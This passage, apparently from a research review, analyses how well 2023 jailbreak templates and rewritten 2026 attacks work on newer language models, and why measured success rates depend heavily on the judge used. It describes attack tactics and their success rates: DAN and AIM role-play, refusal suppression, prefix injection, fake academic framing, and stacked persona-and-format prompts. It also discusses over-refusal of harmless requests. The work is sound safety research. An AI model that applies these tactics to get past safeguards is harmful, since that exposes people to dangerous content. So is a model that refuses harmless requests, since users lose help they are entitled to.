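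The published figures make it possible to work out how often each judge would have reported a success. For example, the judge used by Chu and colleagues caught 98.6% of the 73 real successes, which is 72 answers. Only 23.6% of the answers it flagged were real successes, so it must have flagged 305 of the 330. (The paper's text gives 29% for this last share, but its table shows that 29% is the judge's accuracy.)

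| Judge | Accuracy | Share of answers counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | | 22% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | 8% |
| HarmBench, using a prompted language model | 80% | 34% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, after a keyword check | 78% | 0% |
| Judge from a study of past-tense attacks | 69% | 42% |
| Judge used by Chu and colleagues | 29% | 92% |

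The attack success rate on one set of answers could therefore be anything from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. Accuracy doesn't reliably show which judge to trust, because Llama Guard reached 78% without detecting a single successful attack. The judges would disagree less on an ordinary set of answers, where they can all recognise the plain refusals, but the disagreement is still far larger than most differences between one model and the next.

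Nguyen and colleagues show how such gaps arise. Their attack using rarely spoken languages did best under a keyword count, which treats every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. But of 50 answers they reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Answers written as fiction are also hard to judge. A 2023 attack that asks for a story within a story succeeded on 72% of requests to the open model Qwen3 8B by the keyword count, 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria and 0% according to a trained classifier. By StrongREJECT's criteria, the model refused every request sent without the attack, so this older attack still worked half the time.

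The judge can also change during a long comparison. *JailMeter* ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-5.1 instead of an older model, and the judge no longer identified any real successes. A tester who upgraded the judge along with the tested models could see attack success fall to zero even if no model had improved. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be combined into a single trend line, and only comparisons within a study that uses one judge throughout are informative.

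### The 2023 templates on models from 2025 and 2026

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five role-play templates from Jailbreak Chat on a much newer set of models. Three of the templates, AIM and the two Developer Mode prompts, had each worked on at least half of the requests to GPT-4 in 2023. Another was a version of DAN.

The table pairs older and newer models from the same developer. It shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a plain request and to the same request inside a template, averaged over the templates. The requests cover subjects such as crime, hate and privacy.

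| Family | Older model | Plain | In a template | Newer model | Plain | In a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 3.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 | 4.3% | 33.1% | 3 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Kimi | K2 | 1.3% | 18.0% | K2.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Doubao Seed | 1.6 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 1.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3 235B | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% |

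Attack success fell in three model families and rose in the other three. The rise was slight in Doubao and sharp in Llama. In Qwen, the templates worked almost twice as often on the newer model, which has more than three times as many parameters as the older one. Newer or larger models are therefore not necessarily protected, even against prompts that have been public since 2023.

The two Gemini Flash models show that the improvement can be specific to the attack. The templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 11 in Gemini 2.5 Flash but roughly halved them in Gemini 3 Flash, even though the two models answered plain requests about equally often. A general shift toward refusal would also have reduced answers to plain requests, as it did in Pal's comparison of small and large models. Google must have changed how the system responds to these templates in particular, through training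 or filters, both of which Tong and colleagues mention as possible reasons.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale has the same architecture and number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2 but was optimised for long reasoning. The templates succeeded on 9.6% of requests to the ordinary version and 45.3% of requests to Speciale, so retraining alone can increase attack success nearly fivefold. Speciale also answered 11.7% of plain requests, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary version, which shows that the change weakened refusal in general. Tong and colleagues suggest that specialised reasoning leaves less of the model's capacity for safety, but they did not test this, and Speciale may have had less safety training.

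The main table contains no OpenAI models, but a separate test gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 requests about environmental harm, such as pollution and overfishing. Both models answered 1.4% of plain requests. With the templates, GPT-4o answered none and GPT-5.2 answered 3.9%. The small difference is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. At most, the old templates still have a slight effect on GPT-5.2.

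### Models that did better under attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested known attacks on eight open models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten using published attack methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average across 11 attacks.

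Individual models differed widely from that average. The unsafe rate rose by about 21 percentage points among the three smaller models, which implies an average change close to zero among the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The smaller group includes Qwen2.5 7B, an old model on which the researchers had also tuned the attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

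A model may do better under attack because its developer trained it to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the question inside is harmless. Some requests are also ambiguous when asked plainly, and a prompt full of orders to ignore the rules makes the bad intention obvious. Sexual content had the highest unsafe rate without an attack and was the only subject on which the rate fell under attack, from 20.3% to 17.7%.

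Other explanations involve no improvement in safety. If an attack disguises the request in code, the model may not understand it. The judge may also misread a harmful answer in an unusual format and mark it as safe.

Averaging over attacks can produce the same result. Suppose a model answers 8% of plain requests, one role-play attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the other ten attacks each succeed 4% of the time. The average success rate across attacks is about 5.5%, so the model appears safer under attack, even though the role-play attack more than doubles the rate of harmful answers. Maple and colleagues do not publish each model's results by attack, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

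Across all eight models, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, the highest rate of any category. Attacks that put the request inside a structured format succeeded 32.8% of the time. Direct orders to override the rules stayed below 15%, not far above the rate for plain requests. Role-play is still the most effective of the old conflict-based tactics on this panel, but the smaller models may account for most of its success. If it worked 80% of the time on the three smaller models, for instance, it would average about 9% on the other five.

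The judge adds further uncertainty. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers in the main test even if all of them were safe, yet it flagged 11.08% of answers to plain requests. It must therefore make far fewer errors on ordinary refusals than on the difficult answers in the labelled set. Attacks produce more of those difficult answers, so the judge could distort the difference between attacks and plain requests as well as the rates themselves.

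### Recognised prompts or a settled conflict

These prompts may fail only because later models were trained to refuse them. Developers could have trained on the templates in *ForesightSafety Bench*, which have been public for years, and on many of the harmful requests, which come from older public test sets. Maple and colleagues keep their exact prompts secret to prevent such training, but the methods behind them are published.

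Several results suggest that later models recognize older attack prompts. GPT-4o sometimes answered the LJ-Bench questions when asked plainly, but almost never when the prompt also ordered it to ignore ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 2.0% of the plain requests in *ForesightSafety Bench* and 0.3% of those inside a template. A model that merely resisted the template's instructions should respond much as it does to the plain request, so the lower rate means that the template itself made refusal more likely. Tong and colleagues instead interpret the Claude models' low rates as consistent, deep-seated safety. Gemini 3 Flash's rate also fell with the template, from 3.3% to 1.7%, but this difference represents so few answers that it could be partly chance.

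The subject of the request also matters, so recognising the template cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash resisted the templates on familiar harms, but on environmental harms they raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.6% to 11.1%. The contrast was much larger in Llama 3.3 70B, where the templates raised the rate from 0.0% to 4.3% on familiar harms and from 0.7% to 32.0% on environmental ones. Llama 3.3 refused nearly all the environmental requests when asked plainly, so it could identify them as harmful. The templates still overcame many of these refusals, so the conflict between objectives remained on subjects that safety training had probably covered less.

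Similarly, Tseng and colleagues found that questions about crimes missing from earlier benchmarks, such as embezzlement, tended to get more harmful answers than questions about familiar crimes. Developers may have trained on the older questions, but the new ones may also seem less dangerous. The researchers then reworded the questions by substituting synonyms and by translating them into other languages and back. They kept the instruction to ignore ethics, and scores nearly doubled. The expanded set contains about 20 wordings of each question, so extra attempts may explain some of the increase if the researchers kept the best result. But if training had resolved the conflict between objectives, a model's answers should not depend so heavily on how the user words the question.

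None of these studies put harmless questions in the templates. In 2023, that check showed that Claude v1.3 refused every AIM prompt, even when the question was harmless. A fuller test would also compare a famous template with a private one that uses the same conflict between objectives and that no developer could have seen. If the private template gets harmful answers much more often, the model has mostly learned to recognise the famous one.

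Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that developers have patched many of the old prompts, but the conflict between objectives that those prompts exploit remains in at least some models. In the table below, percentages are attack success rates, and the other numbers are averages on the LJ-Bench scale from 1 to 5. The Gemini 1.0 figures use the looser filter. R1-Distill is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model from 2025 that averaged 1.8 on plain questions. The last row averages several templates, and its later figures include a version of DAN. A blank means that none of the studies used for the table reports a separate figure for that attack on those models.

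| Attack family | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, spring 2023 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to o1 | Gemini 1.0 to 1.5 | Models from late 2024 to 2026 | State of the fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection alone | 28% → 22% | | | | Slightly weakened in 2023 |
| Refusal suppression alone | 28% → 25% | | | | Almost unchanged in 2023 |
| Style rules: short, simple words | 69% → 22% | | | | Weakened in 2023 |
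| Prefix injection with refusal suppression | | 4.0 → 1.6 → 1.0 | 3.5 → 1.0 | o3-mini: 1.1; R1-Distill: 2.5 | Patched in GPT and Gemini |
| Role-play with refusal suppression | | 3.8 → 2.5 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 1.6 | o3-mini: 1.2; R1-Distill: 2.3 | Patched by o1, weakened in Gemini |
| Order to ignore ethics, with refusal suppression | | 4.3 → 1.0 → 1.0 | 2.8 → 1.1 | o3-mini: 1.0; R1-Distill: 2.7 | Patched in GPT and Gemini, but effective on Llama 3.1 8B |
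| DAN | | 4.1 → 1.2 → 1.0 | 2.6 → 3.0 | o3-mini: 1.0; R1-Distill: 2.1 | Patched by OpenAI, persisted in Gemini 1.5 |
| AIM, Developer Mode and similar characters | 84% → 45% | | | Gemini 2.5 to 3 Flash: 33% → 2%; Llama 3.3 to 4: 4% → 30% | Patched in Gemini for familiar harms, persists in Llama |

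## Attacks rewritten for the newest models

If the conflict between objectives persists in current models, an attacker should be able to revive an old tactic with a new prompt. Several teams tried rewritten attacks in 2026 and still got harmful answers from leading models. Success rates against the best-defended models were far lower than in 2023, but they did not fall steadily from one release to the next. It is often unclear whether the successful prompts exploited competing objectives or a gap in safety training.

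### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal was harmful, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI had focused on external filters for GPT-5.6 and on the model itself for Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without its production filters, so the improvement should reflect retraining, scale or both.

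The refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%, which is about a 7.5-fold increase in the odds of refusal. In the formula for refusal under a KL penalty, widening the reward gap by 2β would have the same effect. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over many prompts, but a modest change in the reward could in principle explain the whole improvement even if the objectives still conflict.

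The comparison also exaggerates Astra's advantage. Attacking models such as GPT-Red wrote the fixed test prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers those models' scores. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally robust, each giving harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 attack prompts, with 30 prompts working on both. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that work on the older model, that model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse 70%. OpenAI cannot have selected its prompts this strictly, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them, but the same bias probably explains part of the gap.

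Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's high refusal rates suggest that it learned more than the habits of a single attacker. But this attacker had also targeted earlier models, so its prompts share the bias.

OpenAI's multi-turn test largely avoids both problems. Attackers not used in training talked to each model and changed their strategy in response to its replies. A model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. An attack with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and one with a 41% chance per attempt has a 99.5% chance. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well, which is the best evidence that its resistance extends beyond familiar attacks.

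Astra did even better when a user tried to override instructions from the system or developer, resisting 99.99% of the time. The tests differ in difficulty, so 99.99% and 91.5% are not exactly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the earlier point that ranking instructions by source does little against a user's own harmful request.

### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The persuasion results discussed earlier come from this red-team study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study does not cover the newer Fable 5.2.

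The study used four families of attack. Two are adaptive methods: PAIR, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly, and TAP, a tree search that develops the most promising of several prompts for up to three rounds. The third, persuasion, rewrites the request once, without seeing any reply. The fourth consists of fixed disguises, including encodings, split requests and DAN-style role-play.

Five models from different companies judged every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four called the answer harmful.

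| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | |

Franco did not run the last two families on Fable 5.1. The iterative attacks covered only some of the requests, and different ones for each model, so those two figures are not strictly comparable. (One passage in the paper calls persuasion the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but its counts put tree search slightly ahead, with 685 successes to 597.)

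On Opus 4.8, tree search, which rewrites the attack, succeeded 50 times as often as the fixed disguises. About half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, so new wording mattered more than repeated attempts.

The pooled attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled at Fable 5.1. Whether Fable 5.1 was worse than Opus 4.8 depends on how many judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. If one judge was enough, the rates were 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, they were 1.37% and 4.11%. Fable 5 had a lower rate than either model, however many judges had to agree.

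The result could depend on the attacker, however, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later than the other two models and used a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for every family of attacks, whereas persuasion became 18 times as effective and tree search less than twice as effective. This argument isn't fully convincing, because persuasion gets only one attempt at the wording and so may benefit more from a better writer. But tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half, from 10.17% to 5.49%, which a stronger attacker cannot explain. The models must therefore differ, but the size of the loss is uncertain until someone attacks Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

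Part of Fable 5's advantage came from often giving no answer. It returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models.

| Attempts that got a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
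| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Franco treats the empty replies as refusals by the model. But a trained refusal usually contains words, so Fable 5's external filters may have caused some of the empty replies. Some filters may have been active on the hosted service Franco used, although Franco did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full production safeguards.

The second table does not isolate the effect of the models' training either, because each model replied to a different set of prompts. The prompts that got no reply were probably among the most obviously harmful. Still, the difference in persuasion is too large for missing replies alone to explain.

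The models also failed on different subjects. Across tree search and persuasion, attacks that asked for help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and then white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. An average over all subjects can therefore hide a serious weakness, and an update can make a model more resistant on one subject but less resistant on another.

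In a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied the harmful content. One reply declined to assist with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A judge that reads only the opening would count these answers as refusals. They also show that a model can begin to refuse and then comply, the reverse of refusing after a prefilled agreeable opening.

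### Systems without a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave harmful answers to some rewritten prompts, although neither had a known universal jailbreak. The researchers, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested seven models in June and July on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

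The researchers expected providers to have patched popular prompts, so they wrote new versions of tactics from published research and online communities. This produced 67 building blocks, including invented personas, refusal suppression, false authority, encodings and fabricated earlier replies. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

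An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. In a second round, the attack had to work on half of another 24 requests.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
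| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Finding one with random search and the team's own tools cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, so old tactics still worked on that model once they were reworded and combined.

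The zeros are compatible with Franco's successes. An attack with an independent one-in-ten chance of working on each request would pass the first screen about 0.5% of the time and would almost never work on 54 of 72 requests. Franco's attackers wrote a new prompt for each request, so they didn't need one method that worked on most of them. Many of their successes on Fable 5.1 were also on subjects that Timm and colleagues did not test, such as psychological manipulation.

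The 75% threshold is stricter in practice because the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a human-labelled sample. At that error rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes.

External filters may have stopped many attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have answered. Timm and colleagues used each company's ordinary interface with its deployed defences, whereas OpenAI's 59% refusal rate for Sol comes from the model without production filters. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. But GPT-5.5 lacked this improvement and also had no universal jailbreak, so the newer filters are not the only possible explanation.

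Timm and colleagues used new prompts, but their attacks were still fixed. They left out adaptive methods because of their cost, though they note that such methods can succeed where fixed attacks fail. The zero success rates they found are good evidence that simple recombinations of known tactics no longer defeat the best-defended systems in these domains, but weak evidence that the models inside those systems have resolved the conflict between objectives.

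### Four generations of Gemma

Researchers can run Google's open Gemma models on their own machines, so they can compare them without external filters. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an evolutionary search that mutates and recombines prompts, keeping the highest-scoring prompt for each combination of tactic, encoding and type of harm. The tactics included role-play, claimed authority and hypothetical scenarios.

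The first row of the table gives the share of these surviving prompts that got a harmful answer, averaged over three runs. The second gives the share for 400 harmful requests that the search had not altered.

| | Gemma 1, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 4, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks, harmful answers | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Unaltered requests, harmful answers | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
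| Evolved attacks, any answer but a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Each generation was larger than the last, yet Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack, so scale evidently did not guarantee an improvement. Google also changed the training and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Mitra suggests that adding image input may have disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 also reads images and resisted the attacks best, so any such damage was avoidable.

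Much of Gemma 3's weakness appeared without an attack. The evolved prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 2.9 in the four generations. These factors are rough because the evolved and unaltered prompts are different sets, but they suggest that Gemma 3 had become more likely to give harmful answers in general and was not unusually sensitive to the attacks.

Successful attacks seldom transferred between model generations. When Mitra replayed prompts on a generation they had not been evolved for, the prompts got harmful answers 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Prompts evolved for Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for prompts evolved for Gemma 4 itself. A tester who used only the old prompts would have overestimated Gemma 4's robustness.

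Prompts from later generations also did worse on Gemma 1 than prompts made for it, succeeding at most 7.9% of the time compared with 21.3%. A fixed set of attacks evolved for Gemma 4 would have made the oldest model look safer than the newest. OpenAI's fixed tests of Astra have the same kind of bias, but against the older models.

The old prompts remained better at preventing refusals than at getting harmful answers. Prompts from other generations, replayed on Gemma 3, avoided a refusal 44% to 46% of the time, but only 4.5% to 6.7% got a harmful answer.

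An earlier version of the paper counted every answer except a refusal as a success, so its rates were two to three times as high for the model under attack and 6 to 16 times as high for transfer. Mitra corrected this in November 2026 and withdrew the claims of statistical significance. With three runs per model, even complete separation between two models cannot give a p-value below 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three are that extreme. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but Gemma 2's results ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%.

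The judge, a small model with 8 billion parameters, makes the success rates more doubtful. In a sample, a larger model agreed with 34 of the judge's 46 harmful labels, but the two models' agreement on harmfulness over the whole sample was little better than chance (κ = 0.15). The ranking of the generations is more reliable than the rates, because it was the same when Mitra counted all non-refusals and when the requests were unaltered. The averages again combine subjects with very different results. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, success on cybercrime fell from 83.3% to 1.9%, while success on misinformation remained at 52.8%.

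### Regressions at OpenAI and SpaceX

Timm and colleagues found that ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. As with Claude, the developer had apparently made the model more robust in one subject but not in general.

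OpenAI recorded a smaller regression from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant on a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, although GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor. OpenAI traced some of the Instant model's apparent failures to grader mistakes. It had also removed examples on which all its models were consistently safe, which magnifies the remaining differences.

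OpenAI also failed to keep all of its gains from GPT-6 Astra in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that jailbreak resistance declined and that the company then adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse. Mowshowitz describes the decline as partly mitigated.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an independent example from biology. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone testing only the complete system would have missed the problem.

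This result shows how much refusal can vary between variants of one model. It came from a fixed benchmark rather than an adaptive attack, so it does not show how easily a persistent attacker could have changed it. OpenAI corrected the behaviour before release without training a larger model, which again suggests that safety training and configuration matter more than scale.

### Competing objectives or incomplete coverage

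Unless a successful new prompt exploits the same conflict between objectives as the older attacks, it doesn't show that their principle still works. Recent studies seldom separate tactics finely enough to tell whether it does.

| Tactic | Likely cause of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DAN-style role-play in a fixed template | Competing objectives | At most 0.2% on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, pooled with other fixed disguises |
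| Fixed encodings and ciphers | Mismatched generalization | Included in the same pooled rate |
| Persuasion | Mainly mismatched generalization, sometimes both | 0.4% to 7.6% on three Claude models |
| Academic or professional framing | Mainly mismatched generalization, sometimes both | All four successes in 15 conversations with three models |
| Tree search | Depends on the prompt it finds | 5.0% to 8.8% on three Claude models |

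The academic and professional framings come from *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which used a specially trained model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker held one conversation with each model about each of five harmful goals. Claude gave a harmful answer in two conversations, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 did so in one each. Two of the four successful attacks presented a fake academic abstract as graduate research, and a third presented an attack tool as a network stress test. These three worked immediately. The fourth worked after a refusal, when the attacker recast a phishing email as part of a security awareness exercise.

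Repetition alone achieved little. In conversations where no attack succeeded, the models tended to refuse more firmly in later rounds. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models, and Gemini also faced fewer attacks because the attacker refused to write three. But the pattern resembles Franco's, in which one plausible reason was often enough for an attack to succeed.

Whether these framings exploit competing objectives depends on the definition. In Wei and colleagues' original sense they mostly do not, because a false purpose disguises the harm without adding an instruction that competes with refusal. Fable 5.1's results support this reading, since the model is weakest on subjects that people could plausibly ask about for legitimate reasons, such as manipulation for a researcher or fraud for a compliance officer.

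Under the broader definition, which covers any conflict between being helpful and being safe, the same framings count, and the principle clearly still works. The evidence is thinner under the original definition. The best evidence is from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Timm and colleagues used refusal suppression and personas in many of their combinations. But they withhold the names of the most effective building blocks, so readers can't tell how much those two tactics contributed.

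*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* describes an experiment on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b that shows why combined attacks are hard to classify. The attack combines a table contrasting good and bad answers for an educational purpose, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence in a set data format. The experiment tested ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm.

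| Combination | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting table alone | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Table and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Table and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The paper attributes the attack's success to mismatched generalization, on the grounds that the model had learned to resist each element separately but not in combination. It proposes that handling several tasks at once overloads the model's safety reasoning. But the attack includes a claimed educational purpose, which the paper counts as competing objectives, and its demand for a set format resembles Wei and colleagues' style rules. The result therefore fits both mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

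The table does not report separate results for the persona and the self-rating, so it is impossible to tell whether they reinforce each other or the self-rating alone accounts for most of the attack's success. The reported percentages match the share of categories in which an attack succeeded, so each category is worth 14.3 points, and the table does not show how many of the 70 prompts worked.

A more informative test would make one small change to the attack, keeping the persona, the table and the self-rating but adding a place in the required format for a refusal. The prompt would be just as long and unusual, but the model could refuse and still follow every formatting instruction. If attack success fell sharply, the format had been competing with refusal. If it hardly changed, overload or poor coverage would be the better explanation.

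## The cost in refused harmless requests

If safety and helpfulness inherently compete, models that become harder to jailbreak should also become less helpful. The most direct sign would be over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question only because it came inside the AIM prompt. OpenAI's later models have mostly become more robust without refusing more harmless requests, but the external filters on Claude Fable 5 have blocked a good deal of legitimate scientific work.

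### How testers measure over-refusal

XSTest is a test set whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. One is "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The tester sends each prompt without any attack, and a judge decides whether the model complied. A model that answers 88 of 100 such prompts scores 0.88 and has an over-refusal rate of 12%.

This score means little alone, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect 1. Testers also need the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and can plot the two against each other. If a developer makes a model more cautious about everything, its point on the plot moves along a curve towards more safety and less helpfulness. If the model gets better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, its point moves off the curve, and both shares can rise.

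Suppose a model handles 80% of harmful requests safely and answers 95% of harmless ones. One developer raises the reward for refusing by the same amount on every prompt, which multiplies the odds of refusal by four. A second developer trains the model to recognise harmful requests better.

| Version | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Product of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
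| Original | 80% | 95% | 76 |
| More cautious about everything | 94% | 83% | 76 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 94% | 95% | 304 |

The last column multiplies the odds of handling a harmful request safely by the odds of answering a harmless one (4 × 19 for the original). General caution multiplies the first odds by four and divides the second by four, so the product stays the same. With real data, the product is only a rough guide, because requests within each group differ.

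The formula for refusal under a KL penalty allows the reward to favour refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, provided that the model and the reward model can tell them apart. A trade-off comes from confusing the two groups, and better training can reduce that confusion.

XSTest is a limited test of competing objectives, however, because it mainly checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words. A developer could teach a model to ignore style rules or reject all role-play without changing its XSTest score. A more relevant test would combine harmless questions with instructions to play a character, avoid apologies or begin with certain words.

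### OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

In its *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) compared three models that are now out of date. Higher scores are better on every row.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard harmful requests handled safely | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| XSTest prompts answered | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Harmless requests answered, OpenAI's standard set | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
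| Safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks in StrongREJECT | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The first two scores both rose from GPT-4o to o1-mini, then both fell from o1-mini to o3-mini. Neither change looks like a move along a fixed trade-off, and the product of the odds rose from 29 to 252, then fell to 66. Between GPT-4o and o3-mini, resistance to the strongest jailbreaks almost doubled with no loss on XSTest.

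The choice of harmless prompts affects the comparison. On OpenAI's standard set, o3-mini answered more harmless requests than o1-mini. If the calculation uses this score instead of the XSTest score, the products for the two models are almost equal, at 107 for o1-mini and 104 for o3-mini.

Two other results in the card make it less clear that the improvement came without more refusals of harmless requests. GPT-4o refused 34% of the queries that human testers wrote to provoke harmful answers, while a near-final version of o3-mini refused 56%. OpenAI notes that not all of these queries deserved a refusal, so some of the increase may be over-refusal that the benchmarks missed. In a public jailbreaking contest, the average attack success rate was 4.0% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for the near-final o3-mini. Robustness to live attackers had barely improved, and such a small improvement might add few refusals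 of harmless requests even if the trade-off is real.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. It was also less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would not capture. OpenAI ran the tests without external filters, so the improvement came from the model. Safe-completion training, which rewards useful alternatives over bare refusals, is one method that could produce these results.

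OpenAI built its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours a new model, at least on safety. But Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and if the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests were fixed, Astra would refuse more harmless requests.

Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Opus 5 usually responded safely to single harmful requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Developers ran these tests on their own models, and none of the tests isolates the effect of scale.

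### Filters as a way round the conflict

An external filter can avoid competing objectives because it doesn't have to be helpful. Prefix injection works by making the chatbot unlikely to continue its answer with a refusal. The filter scores the conversation for harmfulness instead of writing an answer, and the system blocks the exchange if the score is too high.

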